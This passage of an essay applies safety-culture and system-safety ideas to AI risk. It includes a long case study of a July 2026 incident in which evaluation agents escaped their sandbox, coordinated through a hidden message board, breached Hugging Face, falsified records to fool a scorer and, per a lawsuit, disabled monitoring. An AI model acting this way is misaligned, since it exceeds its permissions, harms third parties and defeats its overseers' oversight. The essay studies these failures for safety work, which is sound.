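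The tutorial also describes five cultures that tend to produce accidents. The last column of the table shows how each might appear at an imaginary AI company.

| Type of culture | Typical belief or practice | Possible sign at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk acceptance | Accidents are the price of productivity | Managers budget for harmful releases as a normal expense |
| Denial | Risk estimates are unrealistically low | Managers dismiss a warning without investigating it |
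| Compliance | Following regulations is enough | The safety team runs only the tests that the law requires |
| Paperwork | Thorough documents make a product safe | Staff write a long safety report that no designer reads |
| Swagger | Only timid people worry about safety | Researchers mock a colleague who asks for more testing |

A company that tries to leave one of these cultures can end up in another. For example, managers who want to end a culture of denial may order a written risk assessment for every release. If nobody delays a release because of an assessment, the managers have created a culture of paperwork. Leveson recommends that assessors look for evidence that a design is unsafe instead of building an argument that it is safe, because people who set out to reassure their managers will usually find such an argument.

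### Organizational risks in the 2023 overview

The chapter on organizational risks in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* is the fullest application of these ideas to catastrophes from AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that an AI company could cause a catastrophe by accident, even with competent, well-meaning staff and little pressure from competitors. The CAIS summary of the paper begins with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986, killing everyone on board. The other accident cases are Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the 1979 anthrax leak from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people.

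These cases show that accidents would still happen if AI developers stopped racing each other. They are weaker evidence that disasters happen without pressure to deliver, because Soviet officials demanded speed and output even though the Chernobyl plant had no commercial rival, and NASA managers worried about their launch schedule. A single government laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI could face the same kind of pressure from politicians.

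The chapter also argues that AI accidents would be particularly hard to foresee. Nuclear engineers have strict standards and understand their reactors well, whereas AI developers have neither advantage. OpenAI researchers once made a coding error that trained a language model to produce the worst output it could. KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any person, turned out to have a weakness that let amateurs beat it. The dangers of a technology can also stay hidden for years. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons in sprays and refrigerators long before scientists discovered that these chemicals damage the ozone layer.

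Most of these surprises came from ignorance, not from poor safety culture. The chemists could not have learned about the damage to the ozone layer just by caring more about safety. A good culture might still have led them to test for longer, introduce the product more slowly and respond sooner to the first worrying results. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore say that companies should try to stop accidents from growing into catastrophes, since they cannot expect to prevent every accident.

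Their recommendations go well beyond attitudes. They want AI companies to:

- hire outside red teams and offer proof of safety before developing or releasing a system
- release systems in stages, and have an internal board review research before publication
- plan in advance how to handle safety and security incidents
- appoint a chief risk officer and an internal audit team, and involve the risk officer in decisions about training and release
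- adopt the strongest available information security
- devote a large share of resources to safety research, for example 30% of all research staff.

Most of these proposals belong to what Leveson calls the management structure, which makes them easier to check than a promise to care about safety. But a company could reach the 30% target by giving its existing researchers new job titles. The proposal for a chief risk officer also leaves out the most important detail, whether that person can stop a release or only take part in the discussion.

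According to Kroll and colleagues, engineers repeatedly warned that launching the space shuttle Challenger in temperatures below its rockets' design limits would raise the risk of failure. Managers heard the warnings and launched anyway. People at NASA and its contractor had come to accept signs of damage as normal because earlier flights had survived them, a process that the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the "normalization of deviance". The 2023 chapter recommends a culture of inquiry, in which employees question what the organization is doing, but the contractor's engineers had already done so and lacked the power to stop the launch.

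### From a plant to a research field

The IAEA's group wrote about organizations that design, run or regulate nuclear plants. Hendrycks and Mazeika first define safety culture as the attitudes and beliefs of "system creators", a definition that still fits the engineers in one company. Later in the paper, they apply the term to machine learning as a whole. They argue that researchers can improve the field's safety culture with high-quality work that sets precedents and makes concern about safety normal.

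By this wider standard, a researcher who rolls her eyes at mentions of existential risk shows poor safety culture, even if she runs no dangerous system. Her attitude could matter because she may review papers, train students or later work for a company that builds such systems. But its effect on accidents would be much less direct than that of a control room operator ignoring an alarm.

The usual methods for changing an organization's culture are also less available in a research field. Leveson says that top management establishes safety culture by setting goals, rewarding people who raise concerns and providing resources. Machine learning as a field has no top management. Funders and conference organizers come closest, since they decide which research to support or publish, but they can't stop a company from releasing a model.

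The IAEA's definition also assumes some agreement about how significant each safety issue is. Nuclear engineers agree that a core meltdown could happen and would be a disaster. AI researchers have no such agreement about extinction. Kroll and colleagues want a much stronger safety culture in AI, yet they reject the question of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. They think apocalyptic scenarios distract people from risks that arise in real systems. Doubting one particular risk does not make them careless about safety. If "poor safety culture" comes to mean skepticism about existential risk, the phrase will describe one side of a dispute and no longer identify a cause of accidents.

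In *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023), David Manheim writes that the main obstacles include a lack of consensus about which risks deserve priority, a lack of standard safety practices, and the difficulty of changing any culture. In his view, a safety culture for AI would require developers to identify and address risks, use red teams, and put safety ahead of profit. These are habits of organizations, so his account is closer to the original concept than the idea of a field-wide attitude is. The lack of consensus remains an obstacle even for a company that puts safety first, because it still has to decide which dangers its red team should look for.

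Good norms across an industry also don't guarantee a good culture in each company. Dobbe notes that aviation is known for its safety culture, while Boeing's culture produced irresponsible decisions and unsafe designs. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing, under business pressure, added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem had already worked in a military tanker, but the 737 version differed in important ways that the company did not tell pilots about.

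Attitudes across a field can still affect companies through hiring. Kroll and colleagues observe that leading AI experts are scarce enough to choose their employers, and that some change jobs because of how seriously they think a company takes safety. Companies that want to recruit these experts therefore have a reason to listen to them. Researchers could study whether a field-wide culture influences companies in this way, for example by asking people who change jobs why they did so. These moves could also make a careless company worse, since the employees most likely to leave are the ones who would have objected.

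### From minor injuries to catastrophes

Most statistical evidence about safety culture comes from surveys of safety climate compared with workplace injury records. In a 2006 meta-analysis, the psychologist Sharon Clarke found that workplaces with a better safety climate had somewhat fewer accidents, with a correlation of only about −0.2. The evidence for this link was strongest in studies that measured climate first and accidents afterwards.

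Jeremy Beus and colleagues reported a similar correlation in *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), roughly −0.25 between an organization's climate and later injuries. The correlation between injuries and the climate that followed them was slightly stronger, at around −0.3. Part of the connection may therefore come from injuries worsening the climate, as workers who see colleagues get hurt lose faith in their managers. The perception that managers were committed to safety predicted injuries more reliably than any other aspect of climate the studies measured.

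A correlation of −0.25 means differences in climate account for about 6% of the variation in injuries. If both measures are normally distributed, about 58% of workplaces with a worse-than-median climate would have an above-median injury rate, compared with 42% of the others. An improvement of that size would be worthwhile for a company with thousands of employees, but one would expect the most important cause of accidents to have a larger effect. The surveys measure culture imperfectly, so the true effect could be larger.

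The result may not apply to catastrophes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. According to Human Factors 101's *Safety leadership*, the US Chemical Safety Board concluded that BP's senior executives had mostly measured and rewarded personal safety, such as avoiding falls and cuts. They had paid less attention to process safety, which concerns fires, explosions and toxic leaks, and had not provided enough resources to prevent major accidents. Better gloves can reduce minor injuries without making an explosion less likely.

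Researchers cannot easily repeat the injury studies with disasters. Suppose 100 plants with a good safety culture each had a 0.05% chance of a disaster every year, and 100 plants with a poor culture each had a 0.1% chance. Over ten years, the first group would have an average of 0.5 disasters and the second group one. There would be about a 22% chance that neither group had any. Even a factor that doubled the risk would therefore be almost impossible to detect this way.

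Investigations of individual disasters provide some evidence about safety culture. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre names Texas City, the 2001 explosion in Toulouse and the 2005 fire at the Buncefield oil depot in England as accidents that drew attention to culture and leadership at chemical sites. Inspectors can learn a great deal from such cases about how warnings get lost. But investigators know a disaster has happened, so they look for signs of poor culture and usually find some. They rarely examine similar plants that had the same weaknesses but did not have a disaster.

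The parts of safety culture that do not depend on the type of accident are the most likely to matter for a catastrophe. An employee who feels able to report a slippery floor may also feel able to report a model that behaves strangely in a test, if she recognizes the behavior as dangerous. Managers who stop work for a small fault may also stop it for a large one, although the company could lose far more by stopping. An AI company with an excellent record on minor incidents should therefore still check whether its staff are looking for major ones.

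### Can managers install a culture?

Kroll and colleagues named their paper after *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 criticism of the car industry, and the "area under the curve" (AUC), a common score for AI models. They argue that AI developers pay too much attention to such scores and too little to their organizations. Citing the sociologist Susan Silbey, they also warn that engineers who try to correct this tend to treat culture as something to install, like an operating system. For Kroll and colleagues, culture consists of norms and meanings that develop over time and depend on who holds power. Culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the junior pilot still has to do it, and whether the decision stands depends on the organization's willingness to take a short-term loss.

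They apply the same criticism to particular practices. A company may appoint an official critic to question its plans, but experiments with "devil's advocates" have found limited effects when the others know the dissent is only a procedure. To make a difference, critics need independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. Documentation can help people trace how a decision went wrong, or it can become a ritual performed after the decision. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal stress test showed that rising interest rates threatened the bank. Staff responded by changing the risk model's assumptions, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

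A consultant interviewed for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* complained that some organizations carried out hazard analysis mainly to placate newer employees. A systems engineer said that colleagues withheld details from a safety team because they did not consider the team technical enough. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a study of hazard analysis for AI products, describes a circular problem. The analysis can help build a safety culture by revealing organizational causes of harm, such as giving an analyst too little time to review the data before a launch. But a company will spend money on the analysis only if it already values safety.

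This is a serious objection to treating "improve safety culture" as one more item on a research agenda. A paper on anomaly detection may give engineers a better tool but not permission to delay a product.

Defenders of the instrumental approach can cite Reason (1997), who wrote that there is "nothing mystical" about acquiring a safety culture and thought organizations did so through practical measures and collective learning. On this view, people's values often follow their habits. If a company makes it easy to report mistakes, thanks those who do and fixes what they report, employees may come to believe that managers want to know. Leveson is more doubtful about changing rules alone, but she also tells managers to set up reporting systems, redesign incentives and give safety work to their best people. Her advice differs from Reason's more in how soon managers should expect beliefs to change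 than in what they should do.

Kroll and colleagues themselves give the best example for the defense, which is site reliability engineering, the discipline large technology companies use to keep their websites running. Each service has an "error budget". If the target is for a service to work 99.9% of the time, it may fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up its budget, engineers can delay new features until it becomes more reliable. Company leaders can usually overrule them, but the process is deliberately burdensome and includes a written review afterwards. The budget works because leaders agree to the rule before they know which product it will delay, so engineers don't have to argue for the rule again each time.

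An error budget is a tool that managers introduce deliberately. Kroll and colleagues would answer that it works only where leaders have committed to it, and that companies have a clear interest in avoiding downtime. Both points are correct, but they concern the conditions under which the tool succeeds and do not show that it is useless. Defenders of such policies can still claim that well-chosen policies make a safety culture more likely, but they should give up the claim that a new policy will automatically produce one.

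The method is harder to use against existential risk. A website can recover from a 43-minute outage, but humanity can't recover from extinction, so no number of such failures is acceptable. An AI company would have to count warning signs instead, for example by halting releases after ten unexplained security alerts. Employees trying to meet a deadline would then have a reason to explain away the tenth alert or not report it. The US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, suggests a better arrangement. As Leveson describes it, an independent technical authority decides which options are acceptable, and the managers responsible for schedule and cost may choose only among those. An AI company could do the same by letting a safety group rule out unsafe releases before the product managers pick a date.

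### Rules and company assessments

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security, which covers the most advanced models, commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta refused.

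The code gives examples of signs of such a culture. Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, employees can challenge decisions, and people who assess risks have enough independence to do so without bias. Employees say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns and know how to do it. Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report. The company also tells employees about its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against whistleblowers.

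The surveys measure safety climate, so they have the weaknesses already described. Employees who wrongly believe that a model is harmless may give reassuring answers. Reports and the company's response to them are better evidence because they record what people did. But a rise in reports could mean either that employees trust the reporting system more or that the company has become more dangerous. The code presents all these indicators as examples, so a company can meet the commitment without satisfying every one.

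Outside assessors have even less access. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade AI companies. In the December 2025 edition, none of the eight companies received an overall grade above C+. The experts relied mainly on public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the July 2025 edition, the institute reported that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

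Such grades are useful for comparing commitments, but they mostly concern Leveson's upper layers, the rules and visible artifacts. A company with an excellent whistleblowing policy may still have a culture in which nobody dares to use it. An assessor with access to internal records could ask which releases safety objections had delayed in the past year, and which objections managers had overruled.

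## One incident analysed in two ways: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published part of a record of its internal safety decisions, which companies seldom do. An analyst can describe the breach as a chain of events or as a failure of control and check whether the two descriptions lead to different remedies.

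### What happened

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether an AI agent can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true abilities. It ran the agents in isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but they could fetch software packages through a service on OpenAI's network.

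Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to earn a passing score. From July 8 they used the package service to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on dozens of servers and copied private data.

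The agents had already worked out the answers to their tasks. But they assumed that the scoring program would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained the wrong way, so they wanted to learn how to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check for this, and the agents gained nothing from the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that an unknown AI agent had attacked it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later.

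### Who supplied the evidence

Most of the detailed evidence comes from OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning to analyze. OpenAI chose which dates the transcripts covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The three state that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI cut nothing important to their conclusions. They had also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it cannot confirm OpenAI's account of its own decisions.

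The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do much of the analysis. They did not catch it lying, but could not rule out that it had misled them. A company that uses one copy of a model to check another has the same problem.

The two reports also differ on motive. OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attackers mainly wanted to understand the scoring program. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them.

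### The breach as a chain of events

An event-chain account begins with an agent that faces an impossible task. The agent looks for a shortcut, finds a weakness in the package service and reaches the internet. Another agent finds and shares login credentials that Hugging Face users have left exposed. Other agents then use these credentials, along with weaknesses in Hugging Face's software, to get further into Hugging Face's systems.

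Each link in the chain suggests a repair worth making. OpenAI can fix the package service, block internet access, remove impossible tasks, and train agents to stop when they cannot finish a task honestly. Hugging Face can fix its software and revoke the exposed credentials.

OpenAI had tried a repair of this kind before the breach. On July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the package service, and staff investigated and found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The staff rebuilt the service, blocked the path the agents had used, and reported the flaw to the supplier. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and shortly after midnight on July 8 agents were back on the internet by another route.

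The manufacturer of the DC-10 made a similar mistake when it changed only the cargo door. A more thorough investigator might also have found the agents' second route, but thousands of agents could still have searched for a third.

### Who knew what, and when

A systemic account starts from a safety constraint, in this case that agents under test must not affect anything outside the test. OpenAI set its own standard for enforcing this constraint. It writes that its controls balanced security against usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time, and that they varied between kinds of work. OpenAI does not say who approved this balance, so an outsider cannot tell whether anyone was responsible for the constraint as a whole.

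The next thing to establish is what feedback reached the people in control. The table follows OpenAI's account.

| Date | Who had the information | What they learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent was using a message board, and some agents had reached the internet without permission | Agents continued to use both |
| June 27 | On-call response staff | Agents in an ExploitGym test were exchanging messages and probing the network | Staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
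| July 5–6 | Incident responders and their leaders | Agents had taken control of the package service | Staff rebuilt the service, and evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 17 | OpenAI staff | Hugging Face had disclosed an attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | Security staff | Agents were behaving suspiciously on OpenAI's network, and the evidence pointed to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

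The alarm on June 27 worked, and the staff who investigated it connected the messages to the evaluation. Eight days later, the leaders in charge of the next response did not know about the message board or why it mattered. In terms of STAMP, Leveson's accident model, they had an inaccurate model of the process they were controlling. They repaired a damaged service without realizing that the agents had learned to work together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

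Rebuilding the package service erased the old messages but not what the models had learned. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack while the first message board and the first route to the internet were open. When evaluations resumed, its agents found new versions of both. Judging whether a restart was safe required knowledge of the model's training as well as the state of the network.

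There is less evidence about pressure from schedules or competitors. Evaluations resumed the day after OpenAI brought the rebuilt service online, which may reflect haste or confidence in the repair. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of an October article in Fortune, describes an industry in which safety checks compete with launch dates. This general observation does not show that a deadline affected the restart.

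California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes a stronger claim in a lawsuit he filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta blames an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*), so they do not yet establish that poor safety culture caused the breach.

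### Defenses that failed together

OpenAI had several layers of defense, but many of them could fail from the same cause. The barrier between the agents and the internet and the barrier between one agent and another both depended on the package service. Once agents could misuse that service, they could get past both. Counting these barriers as two independent layers would have greatly overstated the protection they gave.

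The second shared cause was OpenAI's policy of not extending the safeguards on its public products to all internal evaluations. The tests therefore ran without the filters that block dangerous requests, the standard instructions to stay within bounds, the second model that reviews risky actions, and the monitor that reads agents' reasoning. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters, which would have blocked the test itself. That reason does not apply to the monitor, which could have watched the agents without limiting what they could do.

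OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible but probably too favourable, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the staff who received one in June let the test continue.

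Agents may also interfere with the monitoring. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. These were small trials aimed at the scoring program, not at human reviewers. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts unless OpenAI means different logs. More worryingly, according to the lawsuit described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This is the kind of deliberately falsified feedback that Sourbut added to Leveson's account of control.

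Another company's safeguards also obstructed Hugging Face's defense. Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, told a conference in Helsinki that his staff could not use closed AI models to analyze the attack because of the models' safety restrictions. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, they eventually switched to an open model they could adapt. The restrictions may have been working as designed, since an analyst's questions about an attack can look much like an attacker's. An investigator who looked only for components that had failed would probably have missed this problem.

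### Remedies and what OpenAI did

The table compares the remedies that follow from each account with OpenAI's response, as it described it on August 26.

| Remedy | Which account suggests it | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the software flaws | Both | Worked with the supplier on repairs |
| Restrict internet access | Both | Removed or narrowed many connections |
| Train agents to stop when a task is impossible | Both | Expanded this training |
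| Make sure that barriers do not depend on one service | Systemic | Began building separate layers |
| Monitor tests as well as products | Systemic | Required it in tests of its more capable models that use tools |
| Decide in advance who can stop a test and who can restart it | Systemic | Began writing clearer rules |
| Isolate models trained while controls were failing | Systemic | Isolated the research model after the breach |
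| Slow development until safeguards catch up | Systemic | Paused some training |
| Let outsiders examine training and management decisions | Systemic | Did not include it in the plan |

The two analyses overlap somewhat, since an event-chain analyst could add monitoring as another barrier. But she would have less reason to ask who may restart a test, because that decision is not a failure in the chain, even though the July 7 restart gave the agents their second chance.

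OpenAI adopted most of the systemic remedies, at least on paper. Perhaps the most useful is that OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is a false alarm. Staff let the June 27 test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would have needed evidence that it was safe to continue.

OpenAI reached these remedies without publishing a control structure or a STAMP analysis. Ordinary security practice already includes independent barriers, monitoring and clear authority during an incident. The breach therefore shows that asking systemic questions leads to a better list of remedies, but not that OpenAI needed Leveson's method to produce it.

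The clearest omission is control from outside the company. OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board oversee the remedies. METR had called for independent investigators who could trace misbehavior to a model's training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. The six-day investigation at OpenAI excluded both subjects. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

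According to the complaint, OpenAI has since told state officials that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are incidents the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that OpenAI had made only 27 of them public, so anyone relying on public reports would have known about roughly a third at most. Leveson's diagram includes regulators and courts for this reason. An investigator who follows a chain of events that ends at Hugging Face's servers would have no reason to consider them.

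OpenAI's most costly response was to pause training. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it moved staff to security and alignment. On August 26 its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to Financiarul, by mid-October OpenAI had also decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety problems, and had suspended training of its most advanced systems.

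A pause can reduce risk even when nobody knows which cause mattered most, because it limits how capable models become while engineers repair the controls. It works only if the company has a good rule for ending it. In August OpenAI said it would test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead with the largest run, but it didn't specify what measurable result would justify going ahead. Managers under pressure could therefore decide that whatever evidence they had was enough.

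### Possible common causes across companies

Several companies may have accidents with the same cause. For example, if they hire the same contractor to test their models, a mistake in the contractor's test environment could let agents from all of them escape. Investigators could examine Irregular, among other firms. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described other incidents, involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute, as separate from the Hugging Face breach.

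Separate incidents can still have a common cause. If Irregular also took part in tests that went wrong at Meta and Google, investigators would have to check whether the environments it supplied shared a fault. Its involvement alone would not establish a common cause, because a firm that tests many dangerous models will be involved in many accidents even if it makes no mistakes.

Training methods are a better-supported candidate. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined the scoring in the July test. According to Financiarul, they found that an agent received the same mark for admitting failure as for being caught cheating. Cheating therefore could not lower the mark of an agent that was unable to solve its task, and Knox thinks this was probably one reason for its behavior.

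In a separate experiment, Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, repeatedly rewarded a model for taking shortcuts. The model became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in one exercise it attacked systems outside its task. Financiarul also cites Fortune's count of more than 100 incidents in which agents from leading laboratories left their test environments. If companies reward results without checking how agents obtained them, their models may also become more willing to break rules, whichever contractor tests them.

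### The agents' own conduct

The agents' conduct may instead have been the decisive fault. They were instructed to use one specified weakness and warned that other methods would fail. Wijk and colleagues found that agents described the attack in their reasoning as out of scope, and even unethical, but joined anyway. More than 90% of 533 agents already on the message board took part. A few refused, so the conditions of the test did not make participation inevitable. Better-behaved agents would have left some tasks unsolved and not carried out the attack, even with the same weak barriers.

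This reading doesn't require the agents to have meant any harm. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was exploring what it could do, fairly cautiously. Such an agent can still cause serious damage if it treats other people's computers as tools for finishing its task.

Better conduct by the agents would have prevented the breach, but their conduct depended heavily on the setting. When OpenAI repeated the test with the software and instructions of its public product, it found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's training had also shaped their conduct. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed forbidden parts of their environment, and some earned rewards for it. A STAMP analyst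 would call this inadequate control over development, so the agents' conduct is part of the systemic account, not an alternative to it.

Even a hundredfold improvement, from 700 attackers to seven, might not have been enough. The company would still have needed barriers, because a single agent found the exposed credentials and shared them with the others. OpenAI also acknowledges that its training still fails to catch some forms of cheating. In contrast, its staff already knew how to stop an evaluation.

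They also had more than six weeks to stop it, between the first sightings in late May and the attack on July 11. The sudden takeover considered earlier might come without such warnings, so the breach is stronger evidence for systemic controls against slow failures than against fast ones.

The breach is also only one case, and investigators chose it because it went wrong, so it cannot show how much the missing monitors or the unclear authority raised the risk. Hugging Face could repair its systems afterwards, but nobody could repair the damage after an existential catastrophe. Part of the outcome may have been luck. Early on July 12, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably ended them, but do not know what it was. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents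 for another eight days.

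## Integration or borrowed vocabulary

A researcher can call something a hazard without carrying out a hazard analysis. Four questions help to tell whether Hendrycks and his co-authors have combined safety engineering with the study of existential risk or mainly borrowed its words:

- Do they carry out the methods that go with the terms?
- Do they check whether the assumptions behind each concept hold for AI?
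- When two borrowed concepts conflict, do they resolve the conflict?
- Do the concepts change their conclusions or priorities?

The effect of a system safety concept on an analysis's conclusions matters most. Researchers can apply a method correctly and learn nothing from it, and they may discover a danger they had overlooked by borrowing a concept loosely.

### Hendrycks's case for time-tested concepts

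Hendrycks and Mazeika write that the concepts in their 2022 guide have "withstood the test of time across dozens of industries". Chemical plants and airliners have little physics in common, so a concept that helps in both probably depends on something else they share. In both, people build and run dangerous equipment under deadlines, without fully knowing how it will behave. AI companies are in the same position. If they rejected every older concept until someone developed a safety theory specific to AI, they would have to rely on intuition in the meantime.

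Kroll and colleagues, who reject the usual framing of existential risk from AI, agree that AI is not too new for traditional safety science to apply. They criticize several works for assuming that people must reinvent safety from scratch, including the 2021 paper by Hendrycks and his colleagues and works by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hendrycks and his colleagues did predict in that paper that software engineering methods would not carry over to machine learning, but Hendrycks can believe this and still borrow older concepts without contradicting himself. A method that requires engineers to read a component's code may fail for a trained model, but engineers can find out why managers ignored a warning in the same way for any kind of component.

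Hendrycks and Mazeika overstate the historical record when they write, citing Leveson and Perrow, that the concepts have allowed people to operate complex, high-risk systems "without catastrophes". Perrow's book, *Normal Accidents*, is about why such systems have catastrophes even when people manage them well. The case for borrowing the concepts needs only the weaker claim that they make disasters rarer.

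### The 2022 guide

The guide's X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire, shows how Hendrycks and Mazeika use the terms in practice. Their instructions list more than two dozen diffuse factors that a researcher might mention, from interlocks to whistleblowers, and their own answers consist largely of terms from the list. They say that outlier exposure, their method for training anomaly detectors, improves incident reports, audits and the study of near misses. They don't say whose reports would improve, or what anyone would do differently after reading them. For a paper on adversarial training, they list "safety culture" and explain that the paper helps build the field by creating a metric, which is not the kind of answer inspectors would expect if they asked about safety culture at a nuclear plant.

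Hendrycks and Mazeika check the assumptions behind system safety concepts more carefully. Their guide adds an idea from military and computer security because AI systems may face or become adversaries. The idea is that researchers can make attacks harder by removing weaknesses, even if they never find a perfect defense. Hendrycks and Mazeika also ask whether safety research makes models more capable, which older industries had little need to consider.

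Other comparisons go unchecked. In the sheet for Jiminy Cricket, their set of text adventure games, Hendrycks and Mazeika compare an "artificial conscience" to an interlock. The interlock on a microwave oven cuts the power whenever the door opens, whatever the oven is doing. An artificial conscience can discourage an action only if it first recognizes the action as immoral, so it may fail on the unusual actions that matter most.

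The guide does not resolve the conflicts between its sources. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Perrow and La Porte together to show that safety involves more than fixing failure modes, without mentioning the dispute between the two men's followers. In the same paragraph they cite Leveson and colleagues, who reject both sides in the title of their article, "Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations". The dispute matters in practice because an AI company that followed La Porte would try to run itself more like an aircraft carrier. One that followed Perrow might stop building certain systems, since he concluded that people should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power.

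The systems view also had little effect on the guide's research priorities. The guide's appendix describes 12 unsolved problems, all of which involve studying or building machine learning systems. None concerns who has the authority to stop a release or how a company should respond to incident reports. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that policy work could also help but is outside the guide's scope, which is reasonable in a guide for machine learning researchers. But the four research areas that contain the 12 problems come from the 2021 paper, so the systems view mostly gave Hendrycks a new justification for priorities he already had.

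System safety concepts changed how Hendrycks and Mazeika judge research. They use Leveson's criticism of the idea of root causes to argue that reviewers should accept indirect benefits. They also compare a model's statements of confidence to the dials in a chemical plant, which operators learn to ignore if the readings are unreliable. This comparison gives researchers a specific reason to study how people use a model's uncertainty estimates, as well as how accurate those estimates are.

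### The 2023 overview and the textbook

The concepts made more difference in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which treats accidents inside well-meaning organizations as a separate danger, one that an analysis of only malicious users and misaligned goals could easily miss. The chapter on organizational risks recommends management practices that a company could adopt, and it checks one important assumption by comparing AI with nuclear engineering. However, the paper does not include a hazard analysis of an AI company.

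The textbook explains the engineering methods in much more detail and discusses their conflicts more openly, including the one between Perrow's and La Porte's followers. It recommends defense in depth but criticizes chain-of-events models. These positions are consistent if designers build systems with layers of defense but don't assume that every accident will pass through a hole in each layer.

The book's layout largely separates single-agent safety from safety engineering. The chapter on single-agent safety comes just before the one on safety engineering, and a reader can follow it without the later chapter. It covers problems such as opaque models, deception and power-seeking mainly as properties of an individual AI system. The safety engineering chapter then uses some of these problems as examples, as when it applies the risk equation to proxy gaming, but its methods have little influence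 on how the book explains single-agent safety.

With fuller integration, for example, an analyst using STAMP would treat deception by an AI system as false feedback to a particular person, such as the manager who approves a release. The analyst would ask what the manager would wrongly believe, which decision that belief would affect, and whether other evidence could correct the belief in time. The answers would link research on detecting deception to a specific decision it is meant to improve.

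| Question | 2022 guide | 2023 overview | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
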